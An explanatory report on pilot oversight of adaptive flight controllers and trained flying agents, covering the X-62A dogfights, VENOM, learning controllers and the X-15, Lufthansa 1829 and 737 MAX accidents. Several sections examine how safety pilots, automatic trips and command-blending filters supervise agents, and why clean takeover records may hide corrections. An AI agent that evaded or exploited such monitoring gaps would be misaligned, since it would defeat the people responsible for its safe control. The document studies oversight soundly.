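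The F/A-18 flights had already shown that Cooper-Harper ratings can miss things pilots notice. With reduced pitch damping, one pilot gave all three controllers a 4 for reaching the target, but called the extended one "not my favorite controller" and said he would have liked to give it a 4.5. Pilots also noticed "pitch bobbles" while getting into position for tracking runs, before the rated task began. The simulator sessions had often skipped these set-up manoeuvres.

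By the earlier decision rule, annoyance matters most on a healthy aircraft, where a pilot loses little by switching the controller off. A pilot might reasonably turn off a controller that twitches in cruise, but it could then still be off when the aircraft was damaged. A nuisance rating could therefore help identify controllers that pilots are likely to turn off in ordinary flying, but it would not show how many pilots do so or whether they would be right to.

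### Reducing the pilot's command

If the pilot and the controller are both overcorrecting, reducing the effect of the pilot's stick movements may stop an oscillation without removing the learned correction. The engineering company Systems Technology built the Smart Adaptive Flight Effective Cue to do this. It counters oscillations by adjusting the gain between the stick and the flight controller, and pushes back through the stick so the pilot knows it is active.

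In the earlier example, where the pilot and the controller both made up for weak ailerons, halving the command gain would restore the phase margin to about 38 degrees. Without the push from the stick, a pilot who feels the weaker response may move the stick further and cancel the reduction. But a pilot who has not learned what the push means could mistake it for another fault.

Three test pilots each flew two sorties with the system in a Calspan Learjet, a business jet whose computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The engineers simulated failures and used an adaptive controller that had flown successfully in earlier programmes. In these Learjets, a safety pilot normally sits beside the test pilot and can disengage the simulation and take over with the ordinary controls. Systems Technology did not report in its summary whether a safety pilot did so during these tests, or what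 ratings the pilots gave. The summary therefore does not show whether the cue would make pilots less likely to switch the controller off.

### Steering a simulated rocket by hand

In late 2013 NASA used the same F/A-18 to test the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System, a large rocket. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, by Hanson, Miller and colleagues, describes how the aircraft's computers made it pitch like the rocket, including the effects of a bending structure and fuel moving in the tanks. Two pilots flew 25 trajectories with manual steering, in six scenarios. For about 70 seconds at a time, they tried to keep the nose dropping at 0.75 degrees per second while following an error needle.

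The adaptive controller multiplies the baseline steering command by a gain between 0.5 and 2. The gain rises when the rocket follows its commands poorly, falls when the controller detects rapid oscillations in its own commands, and otherwise returns slowly to 1. The slow return to 1 is meant to leave a healthy rocket's control almost unchanged.

The pilot could switch from automatic guidance to manual steering by pressing the nose wheel steering button on the stick. The button did not turn off adaptation, so the controller could keep changing how strongly the simulated rocket responded while the pilot steered. The test card for each run specified whether adaptation was on or off.

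Hanson and colleagues measured how hard the pilots worked the stick in two ways:

- **Aggressiveness** is the average size of the pilot's command after subtracting its slowly changing part, as a fraction of the full command range.
- **Duty cycle** is the number of times per second that the pilot reverses the command by at least 10 percent of the full range.

The full range here was 4 degrees per second. If a pilot moves the command abruptly between 0.5 degrees per second above a steady value and 0.5 below it, reversing once a second, the aggressiveness is 0.5/4, or 0.125, and the duty cycle is 1 per second. Holding the stick steadily to one side scores zero on both measures, even if it is tiring.

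Neither aggressiveness nor duty cycle is enough by itself to measure a pilot's workload. In one unstable scenario without adaptation, a pilot moved the stick to its full range but reversed it only about every eight seconds, so his aggressiveness was high but his duty cycle was low. With adaptation, he used smaller, more frequent movements and gave a better PIO rating. The measures also omit concentration. In another run, adaptation reduced the same pilot's measured workload, but he said he had to concentrate more.

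With the simulated rocket working normally, each pilot twice compared flying with and without adaptation. In three of these four comparisons, adaptation raised the measured workload and gave an equal or worse PIO rating. The controller mistook the pilots' quick stick movements for structural vibration and lowered the gain. This weakened the response, so the pilots pushed harder, which lowered the gain again. Unlike in the aileron example, the trouble began because the controller weakened the pilot's commands.

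A scenario with wind shear and two failed steering actuators was worse. On one pilot's first attempt with adaptation, the gain swung between 0.5 and 2, so the same stick movement could have four times as much effect at one moment as at another. He described a growing oscillation and gave a PIO rating of 5. On his second attempt, he used much gentler control, gave a rating of 4, and tracked about as well as without adaptation.

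One pilot dealt with the problem by changing his technique. The paper does not report that either pilot switched adaptation off during a run. Hanson and colleagues doubt that a crew could rely on this change in technique, because the crew would probably steer by hand only after a failure, when pilots tend to tighten their control.

Adaptation helped in some unstable scenarios. In one, with adaptation off, a pilot's commands made the simulated fuel slosh more and more, and the load on the rocket reached its limit after about 48 seconds. The same pilot completed the scenario with adaptation on. In another, the rocket's structure bent too far in every run, but much later with adaptation on. Software disengaged the research system whenever the estimated load or bending would have destroyed a real rocket, which happened both with and without adaptation.

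Hanson and colleagues recommend against combining this adaptive controller with manual steering unless engineers redesign one of them. They suggest filtering the pilot's rapid commands or using a stick that stiffens when the pilot moves it quickly. Turning adaptation off when the pilot takes over would prevent the conflict, but would also remove the protection that adaptation provides against sloshing fuel.

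### What direct control cost on the AirSTAR aircraft

The disadvantage of switching off the controller is clearest in tests of AirSTAR, a remotely piloted 5.5 percent scale model of an airliner. Cunningham, Cox and colleagues, in *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control*, report that one pilot flew it in September 2010 using eight control laws and a direct mode without feedback. From a ground station, he repeatedly lined the aircraft up with an imaginary runway 1,000 feet above the ground.

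The engineers simulated damage by using some of the control surfaces to reduce the aircraft's pitch stability and roll damping. The milder setting left the aircraft with almost no natural stability or roll damping, and the more severe one made it unstable in both pitch and roll. The table gives the pilot's Cooper-Harper ratings.

| Control law | No failure | Neutral stability | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
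| Composite adaptive | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| L1 adaptive | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Derivative-free adaptive | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Robust linear | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Two linear optimal designs | 4 each | 7 each | 9 each |
| Linear with automatic thrust | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Stability augmentation | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Direct control | 4, then 5 when repeated | 10 | Not attempted |

In direct mode, the pilot lost control as soon as the engineers engaged the neutral-stability setting, and he rated the mode 10 on all three attempts. Every other control law did better. With no failure, however, direct mode first received a 4, the same as four of the other control laws. A pilot who had practised switching to direct mode only on an intact aircraft would have had no warning of how badly the aircraft could handle in that mode after damage.

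On the intact aircraft, a slight suspicion of a fault could justify switching to direct control. With neutral stability, if keeping a faulty controller would also lose the aircraft, the pilot should switch only if a fault is more likely than not.

Even a controller that helps the pilot can feel faulty. At the unstable setting, the composite adaptive controller tied for the best rating, 7, and with most of the alternatives the pilot nearly lost control or did lose it. Yet he called the composite controller "a little bit of a wild ride", because the roll oscillations grew and then suddenly died down, and the control law's response seemed to change rapidly.

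Cunningham and colleagues also tried freezing half of the elevator. This made precise turns harder in direct mode, but the feedback controllers compensated so well that the pilot could not tell when it happened. They dropped this failure because it did not help them compare controllers. As with the stabilizer failure in the airliner simulator, a pilot who switched to direct control after the elevator froze would face a failure that the controller had masked.

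A safety pilot watched the aircraft from the ground and could take over by ordinary radio control or end the flight. Changing the control law took two switches, one to arm it and one to engage it, and software kept the surface commands from jumping during the change. This smoothing would have prevented a sudden lurch but would not have made the damaged aircraft controllable in direct mode. The flight test engineer turned the simulated failures on and off when the pilot asked. The pilot abandoned several runs, including one with stability augmentation in which the aircraft reached a roll rate of about 120 degrees per second. Cunningham and colleagues do not report that anyone switched from an adaptive controller to direct control during a run, so how much this would worsen control has to be inferred from separate runs.

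The paper describes the study as an initial screening because it had one pilot and few repeated runs. The model aircraft also responds about four times as fast as a full-size airliner, which gives the pilot less time to react. Turbulence was strongest on the direct-control flight, though the pilot said it made no difference once the failure was active.

Direct control is also the harshest fallback. At neutral stability, the pilot rated both the robust linear controller and the L1 adaptive controller 5, so switching from one to the other might have made little difference to him. At the unstable setting, he still rated the L1 controller 7 but lost control with the robust linear controller.

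## Flights of trained agents with a pilot ready to take over

Pilots only watch while a trained agent flies, whereas they usually flew by hand when using the adaptive controllers. Press releases and news reports describe most flights by trained agents. They generally mention that a pilot was aboard and could take control, but give much less detail about how often or why pilots did so.

### Dogfights in the X-62A

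The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Trained agents flew it in close-range air combat for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the month an agent first fought an F-16 with a human pilot. After the earliest flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. DARPA's *ACE* page reports more combat flights in 2024.

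The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the distance between them shrank by a mile every three seconds. A safety pilot who needed three seconds to notice a bad turn, decide and press a switch would have had to start reacting while the other aircraft was more than a mile away.

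Neither Kohler nor Defense One says exactly what the agent commanded. It may have moved the control surfaces directly or sent roll-rate and acceleration commands to a conventional inner loop. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), describes other software on the X-62A that adjusted commands before they reached the aircraft's existing control software, so the agents may also have sent their commands through that control software. If they did, a safety pilot who took over would have had an aircraft that handled as usual.

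Two pilots were aboard for the September 2023 dogfights. Kohler writes that safety pilots on the X-62A can disengage the agent independently, and that the lack of such control was one reason machine learning had been kept out of flight-critical systems. He adds that the pilots did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

In May 2024, an agent flew the X-62A with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot sat in the back and that neither of them touched the controls. This report is clearer than Kohler's because it describes what both people did, but it covers only one flight.

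### Why "no takeover was needed" is weak evidence

Kohler's statement covers the dogfights, and he does not say how many of the 21 flights included one. If pilots have to take over on a fraction q of flights, the chance of completing n flights without a takeover is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 percent and solving for q gives a rough upper limit on the takeover rate after a clean record.

| Flights without a takeover | Upper limit on the takeover rate |
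|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |

Even if none of the 21 flights had involved a takeover, pilots might still need to intervene on about one flight in eight. This estimate assumes that every flight tested the same agent under similar conditions. But Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Defense One reports that Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said the team could even switch between versions of an agent in the air. A flight without a takeover in December is therefore only limited evidence about the agent that flew in September.

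The takeover criteria matter as much as the number of flights. Under the earlier decision rule, a safety pilot with plenty of height and a healthy F-16 should switch off the agent on slight suspicion. If the ACE pilots followed that rule, having no takeovers would be encouraging. But if they let the agent continue until it was about to break a distance or altitude limit, it would show only that the agent stayed within those limits.

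Valpiani's remarks suggest the second approach. He said that the agents had behaved in some ways the team did not expect, and that trust in the programme meant achieving the objectives of the dogfight while complying with established norms for flying. Unexpected behaviour alone may therefore not have justified a takeover, although he did not say when it occurred or what instructions the safety pilots had.

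A safety pilot is also only one of several people who can end a test. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out the roles for a hypothetical flight test of a neural network flying as a wingman:

- The test engineer turns the network on at the start of each test point and off at the end.
- The control room chooses the test points and decides whether to terminate a test.
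- The safety pilot watches for violations of the safety limits, is ready to take control at any moment, and flies the aircraft between test points.

In this arrangement a human takes control after every successful run, so a count of all handovers would include many unrelated to the network's behaviour. A count of only the safety pilot's interventions would leave out runs that the control room or an automatic monitor stopped. If the control room stopped 4 of 50 runs, the monitor stopped 6 others, and the safety pilot stopped none, the team could truthfully report that no pilot had to take over, although one run in five ended early.

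The X-62A has automatic protection of this kind. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called the design of its "safety trip system" key to testing agents, because the team could change an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. Without knowing how often the system tripped, readers cannot tell whether the safety pilots had nothing to correct or the software usually acted first.

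Software can also intervene without a distinct moment of disengagement. Singletary and colleagues tested a filter on the X-62A that continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. As the predicted path gets closer to a limit, the filter blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the command. The backup's weight, λ, ranges from 0, which leaves the original command unchanged, to 1, which replaces it completely. In a simple weighted average with λ at 0.25, a command to roll right at 60 degrees per second and a backup command to roll left at 20 would combine into a roll to the right at 40.

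This filter supervised a human pilot in 14 test scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. If a similar filter supervised an agent, it could correct a dangerous command before the safety pilot saw any reason to act. A useful record would then need to include how often and how far λ rose above zero.

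### Intercepts of a live aircraft in 2026

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School finished a series of X-62A flights called HAVE HEAT. An agent used data from an infrared sensor under the aircraft to find a T-38 jet and fly into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

The agent did more of the task in HAVE HEAT than in the dogfights. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that human operators had locked on to the targets in the earlier tests, while in HAVE HEAT the agent did so itself. So when the agent makes a strange turn, it may be flying badly, or it may be flying well towards something the sensor has misidentified. A display showing the agent's target would help the safety pilot tell which.

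Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful but does not say how many the agent attempted. Neither its release nor the Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, mentions safety pilots, takeovers or automatic trips. Eight flights without a takeover would give an upper limit of 31 percent on the takeover rate per flight, by the calculation above, but neither account says that there were no takeovers.

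Kohler's article also describes a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put another company's agent on the X-62A. The programme tested stronger safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users. Stronger rules should make the flights safer, but they also make a low number of pilot takeovers less informative about the agent.

### VENOM and the Gripen E

The X-62A is a unique aircraft that engineers have spent decades adapting for research. For VENOM, the Air Force and DARPA instead modified several standard F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an agent had controlled one of them in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The VENOM Autonomy Kit connects the agent to the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and agent control.

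Because the core software is unchanged, the F-16 should handle as the pilot expects after taking over. But the pilot may still have to recover from an unusual attitude or speed, for example if the agent has just rolled the aircraft upside down or let it slow down in a climb. DARPA does not say whether moving the stick would also disengage the agent, which might matter to a pilot who grabs it before remembering the switch.

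DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights* (2026) adds that the modified F-16s began flying in June to check that the new equipment worked safely, and that agents began controlling them in July. It appeared on the same day as DARPA's announcement, so the agent-controlled flights it describes took place within about two weeks. Neither account reports the number of flights or whether a pilot took over.

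DVIDS describes a solo test pilot taxiing out for a flight. It also says that pilots monitor the agent and make sure the tests meet their objectives. If one pilot does both alone, they could be slower to notice that the agent is doing something wrong because they are also attending to the test. The X-62A dogfights had a second pilot to share this work.

DARPA intends to move from flying one AI-controlled aircraft to flying several together, according to Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. A safety pilot will then have to judge what the agents in the other aircraft are about to do. Taking over could be risky if those agents expect the pilot's aircraft to continue its manoeuvre.

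In June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that a Gripen E fighter had flown with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft in combat exercises beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. One of the first three flights was against a real Gripen D. The Gripen E has only one seat, so the same pilot had to respond to the agent's cues and be ready to take back control. Long-range combat generally gives a pilot more time than a dogfight, but the pilot can't see the opponent and has to judge the agent's manoeuvres mainly from the displays.

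### A learning controller on an unstable aircraft

NASA's Learn-to-Fly tests give a better idea of what a takeover can cost. They used the E1, an unmanned aircraft that a pilot could fly by radio from the ground. Its software estimated the aerodynamics in flight and used the results to update the controller five times a second. This adaptive controller could begin with a very poor model of the aircraft. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021), in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models*, describe three modes:

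- In **safety mode**, the pilot has direct control. The pilot used this mode for take-off and landing and could return to it at any time.
- In **pass-through mode**, the pilot still flies, but the computer can add small test movements or a feedback signal that makes the aircraft unstable.
- In **full autonomy mode**, the computer flies and the pilot's stick has no effect.

Snyder and colleagues first tested the aircraft with its normal, stable handling. Once the autopilot had learned from a period of manual flying, the pilot handed over control. They saw no significant transients when it first took over. They then disengaged and re-engaged it several times at different headings, bank angles and speeds. These disengagements were part of the test, so their number doesn't indicate how often a pilot might distrust the autopilot.

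The team then made the aircraft unstable in pitch, so that a small movement of the nose tended to grow. Static margin measures pitch stability and is negative for an unstable aircraft. At a margin of about −10 percent, the ground pilot could fly the aircraft with large stick movements, though the nose wandered. At −16.4 percent, he could barely control it, even with the stick at or near its limits. At the same margin, the learning controller oscillated in pitch a couple of times and then settled into fairly smooth flight.

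A pilot watching those first oscillations would have had good reason to intervene. The controller was still using its initial assumption that the aircraft was stable, and an adaptive correction had to keep the aircraft flying until the software learned otherwise. A few seconds later, the controller was doing much better than the pilot could. If he had switched to pass-through mode then, with the instability still on, he would have had to fly an aircraft he could barely control.

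A stability proof might have helped a pilot decide to wait, but it did not cover the way the software updated its model. Each change of model also changed the response that the controller was trying to produce. Switching between stable responses can itself cause instability if the changes come too quickly. For the range of responses they considered, Snyder and colleagues calculated that each one had to last at least

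ln(4.5) / 0.7 = 2.15 seconds

for their proof to apply. The software updated every 0.2 seconds, more than ten times as often. They note that the condition is probably stricter than necessary, because the model settled within a few seconds and then stopped changing much. The flights support this, but for those first few seconds the pilot had no guarantee that the oscillations would die down.

### Reinforcement learning in the inner loop

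Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to small helicopters well before these tests. *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) cites several projects, including one by Pieter Abbeel and colleagues that first estimated a helicopter's dynamics from flight data and then learned to perform manoeuvres such as flips. A ground pilot can let a small helicopter get into more trouble before taking over because nobody is aboard, and the pilot can't feel it move. Experience with such aircraft is therefore a poor guide to when pilots in a cockpit would intervene.

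The Citation II trials used reinforcement learning in the inner loop of a much larger aircraft with pilots aboard. Five trials missed the specifications, all of them among the first ten, in which the controller learned a model, trained on it and stopped learning before the test. All three roll trials among those ten failed. In one the response oscillated, and in the other two the aircraft drifted from level flight.

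Konatala and colleagues then let the controller keep learning throughout each trial, and the remaining 11 trials all met the specifications. This is a clear improvement, although the team was also refining the test signals and the length of the learning phase. If the 11 trials are treated as independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 24 percent, so it is too early to tell a pilot that the problem is gone.

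A failed trial is also different from a pilot takeover. The published list of trials records whether the controller met its specifications, but not who ended each trial or how. In the two trials that drifted, a pilot may have had to level the aircraft, or the trial may have run to its end. Some trials marked as successful had oscillations, which could have bothered a pilot.

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, by Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), describes two computers aboard the aircraft, one for adjusting the controller and one for displaying live data on its condition so that the team could watch the learning. An engineer at that display might see that the estimated model had the wrong sign before the pilots could recognize the problem from the aircraft's motion. An ordinary crew, with no engineer watching, would need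 an automatic warning instead.

The same paper lists requirements the team did not verify, including learning in turbulence, coping with an engine failure and acceptable handling qualities. In each trial, the controller controlled only pitch or only roll, while the other controls stayed at their steady-flight settings. A pilot using the controller in rough air would face several of these untested conditions at once, and might well switch it off sooner than the trial results suggest.

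## Accidents and incidents in which crews faced an unwanted control law

The rocket-powered X-15 that broke up in November 1967 had an adaptive controller. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes its loss as the only flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Airline crews faced an unwanted control function on a Lufthansa Airbus in 2014 and on three Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, but those functions followed fixed rules and acted on false sensor readings. The four airline flights therefore provide evidence about how crews recognise and switch off a control function, but not about controllers that learn.

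### How the X-15's controller set its gain

Only the third of the three X-15s had the adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. It adjusted the gain in each axis to keep it as high as possible without making the control loop unstable, because a high gain makes the aircraft follow the reference model closely. The highest safe gain changes greatly during a flight to the edge of space. Near the top, the control surfaces have almost no effect, so the gain can go to its maximum. On the way down, the surfaces quickly become effective again, and the gain has to fall.

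The MH-96 found the limit by watching for the start of an oscillation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the test as

y = |G·δ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would begin, and k is the amount of oscillation the designers allowed. The gain rose when y was negative and fell when y was positive. The system therefore had a small limit cycle, an oscillation of constant size, at its ideal gain.

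The method needed no airspeed measurements and no accurate model of the aircraft. But turbulence, electrical noise and quick stick movements could lower the gain when it should have stayed high, because they all contain some of the frequencies that the filter passes. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the gain differed from its ideal value most of the time, usually without the pilot noticing.

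An excessive gain was more dangerous. Suppose the electronics can carry a signal of up to 10 units (an invented figure), and a large, slow command of 15 units carries a ripple of 2 units. The total varies between 13 and 17, so the electronics saturate: their output stays at 10 and the ripple disappears. The gain changer detects no oscillation and raises the gain, which makes the loop unstable. The oscillation then grows until the surfaces are moving at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second. At that rate, a sweep of 30 degrees takes more than a second, so each correction arrives late and keeps the oscillation going. While the electronics remain saturated, the gain changer cannot detect the oscillation that should make it lower the gain.

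The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up all the available movement and leave none for roll. NASA describes two flights on which the pilot briefly lost roll control in this way. One began with a fairly modest pitch command combined with some roll.

### The last flight of the third X-15

Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force flew the aircraft to about 266,000 feet on 15 November 1967. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

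| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod begins to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:21 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have dropped out |
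| 2:58 | He changes to a left-hand stick that fires the control rockets directly |
| 3:32 | He says the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in a steep inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that the electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains too low and slowed their return. Low gains mattered even where the air was too thin for the control surfaces to work, because the MH-96 brought in the control rockets based on the gain. The noise could therefore also interrupt the rockets, which probably explains why Barshi and colleagues call them intermittent during the wing-rocking.

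Adams seems to have realized that the automatic rocket control was working badly, since he changed to the left-hand stick. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 at the same time, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot under an extremely high workload. He may also have misread his main attitude display, which he had switched to a rarely used precision mode. If Barshi and colleagues are right, his trust in the controller had little to do with the outcome.

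The limit cycle began 92 seconds after that omission, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds later. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) say in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the accelerations incapacitated Adams once the limit cycle began. A procedure for disengaging the MH-96 when a limit cycle appeared would have been of little use to him by then.

The pilot could also keep the MH-96 engaged with its gains fixed at a low setting, or disengage one axis at a time. On the controller's first flight, in December 1961, Neil Armstrong fixed the gains for part of the flight and later disengaged the yaw axis because a limit cycle had returned and he did not want it during landing. This is a rare record of a pilot switching off part of an adaptive controller because of its behaviour, and he did it with time to spare. With the MH-96 off, the stick still moved the surfaces through the original mechanical linkage,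 but the aircraft had less damping.

Barshi and colleagues think disengaging the MH-96 when Adams changed sticks would probably have prevented the limit cycle, whose loads destroyed the aircraft. He would still have entered the spin and had to recover from an inverted dive. They are more confident that the flight could have been saved if the control room had ended the mission when the signs of malfunction became clear. Instead, controllers kept telling Adams that he looked good.

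### What investigators made of the X-15 accident

The Air Force and NASA accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo, and found that the electrical disturbance had added to the pilot's workload. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended adding a heading indicator to the control room and medically screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo.

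The later NASA studies emphasize the equipment more. Barshi and colleagues call the vertigo explanation speculative and find no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres. That finding doesn't cover the last minute before the spin, when disorientation would have mattered most. Orr and colleagues trace his decisions to failures in the electrical, control and instrument systems, and to oversights in cockpit design. By this account, Adams could hardly have worked out what the controller was doing, because his instruments were unreliable and his control was intermittent.

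Dydek and colleagues studied the accident as a control problem by simulating the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight and entered a spin, and the gain system went into a limit cycle. The aircraft completed the flight when simulated with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. They claim that every X-15 flight would have been safe with today's controllers.

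This claim goes well beyond the simulation. The 80 percent loss is assumed and differs from the mechanism in the NASA reports, in which noise lowered the gains in all three axes. Dydek and colleagues limit the travel of their simulated actuators but mention no rate limit, although the real limit cycle depended on one. An automatic loop also replaces the pilot, so the simulation cannot reproduce the misread display or the forgotten switch. The simulation does support the narrower conclusion that the MH-96 had no guarantee of stability after a sudden loss of control effectiveness and that later designs can provide one under stated conditions.

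### Lufthansa 1829 and two frozen sensors

The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 had far more time. On 5 November 2014, their Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao, bound for Munich. The A321 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, and each feeds its own air data unit. When the angle reaches a threshold, a protection in normal law lowers the nose to prevent a stall and limits how far the pilot can raise it.

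According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the first sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees at 07:56 and the second at 4.6 degrees a minute later. The readings were harmless at first because the threshold was higher. But the threshold falls as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. By the top of the climb, the threshold was 0.3 degrees below the recorded angle, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*.

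At 08:03 the captain noticed that the band marking the protection on the speed display was rising abnormally. The first officer reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. Accelerating is the right response to flying too slowly, but here it lowered the protection's threshold further. He then switched off the autopilot and made a brief nose-down input, but the nose kept dropping. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet in roughly a minute.

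As the captain took over, the flight control computer rejected the third air data unit. Its sensor was working, but its readings differed from those of the two frozen sensors, which happened to match. A monitor that uses majority voting can reject the only correct reading in this way. With the third unit out, the captain could hold the aircraft level, but only by keeping the stick two thirds of the way back.

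The crew exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's maintenance engineers. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that the crew first switched off the third unit at the engineers' suggestion, which had no effect because the computer was already ignoring it. About twelve minutes later, the engineers wrote that the other two sensors seemed to have frozen. The interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, records a message at 08:57 suggesting that switching off the second unit might be enough, and the crew did so at 08:59.

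The protection had been using false readings, but no cockpit switch turned it off by itself. The crew therefore removed the data it needed, which forced a reversion to alternate law. They no longer had to hold the stick back, and the automatic trim and autopilot worked again. They continued to Munich without the protection.

The crew made the successful switch selection about 55 minutes after the first abnormal sign, but only two minutes after the right suggestion. They spent nearly all of the delay diagnosing the problem, and had time to do so only because the aircraft would fly level while they held the stick back. In its emergency directive of December 2014, reproduced in *Airbus Alpha Protection*, the European Aviation Safety Agency warned that in the worst case even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping.

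The directive therefore gave crews a procedure that required much less diagnosis, since they did not have to work out which sensors had frozen. If the nose kept going down, pulling back on the stick could not stop it, and the speed was above the normal minimum, they were to leave one air data unit on and switch off the other two immediately. The speed condition helps distinguish a false activation from a real approach to a stall, in which switching off the protection could be fatal.

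### Three flights of the Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) trimmed the nose down at high angles of attack by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the large pivoting tail surface to which the elevators are attached. MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

A pilot could stop an MCAS activation with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, so if a pilot corrected only half of each movement, four full activations would leave it 5 degrees out of position. Two cutout switches on the centre pedestal removed power from the trim motor. This disabled both MCAS and the pilot's electric trim, so the crew had to trim the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

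On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar with a replacement sensor that gave false readings. Aviation Safety Network reports that the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, activated as the nose came up, and an airspeed warning followed at 400 feet. The captain decided that his own display was unreliable and gave control to the copilot. After three automatic nose-down movements, the crew turned off the trim with the cutout switches. When they turned it back on to see what would happen, the problem returned, so they turned it off again. They then flew to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel.

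Turning the trim back on was a useful test. If a problem stops when a pilot switches a function off and returns when the pilot switches it back on, that is much better evidence that the function is the cause than the problem stopping alone. The crew could take this risk because the aircraft was controllable, and they also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help.

None of this helped the next crew. FlightGlobal reports that the captain recorded three faults in the maintenance log but not the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or the use of the cutout switches. The crew had also returned the switches to normal after landing, so the engineers found no sign that they had been used.

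On 29 October the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610. According to *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX* (2019), the captain gave control to the first officer without discussing how hard the aircraft was to fly or how often it needed nose-up trim. The crew did not use the runaway-stabilizer checklist or the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

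The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) is the official account by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. According to the findings that AirInsight quotes, nothing in the cockpit immediately connected the stabilizer's movement with the runaway-stabilizer procedure, and the pilots had not reviewed the procedure in their training for the new model. The two crews received similar alerts on consecutive days, but only one used the switches, so it is hard to say what an average crew would have done.

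Before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told crews about the cutout switches. The first officer suggested using them, and the captain agreed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* puts this exchange at 05:40:37 on the voice recorder, roughly 40 seconds after the first MCAS movement. By then the stabilizer was well out of position. Starting about half a minute later, both pilots strained to turn the hand wheel but could not move it.

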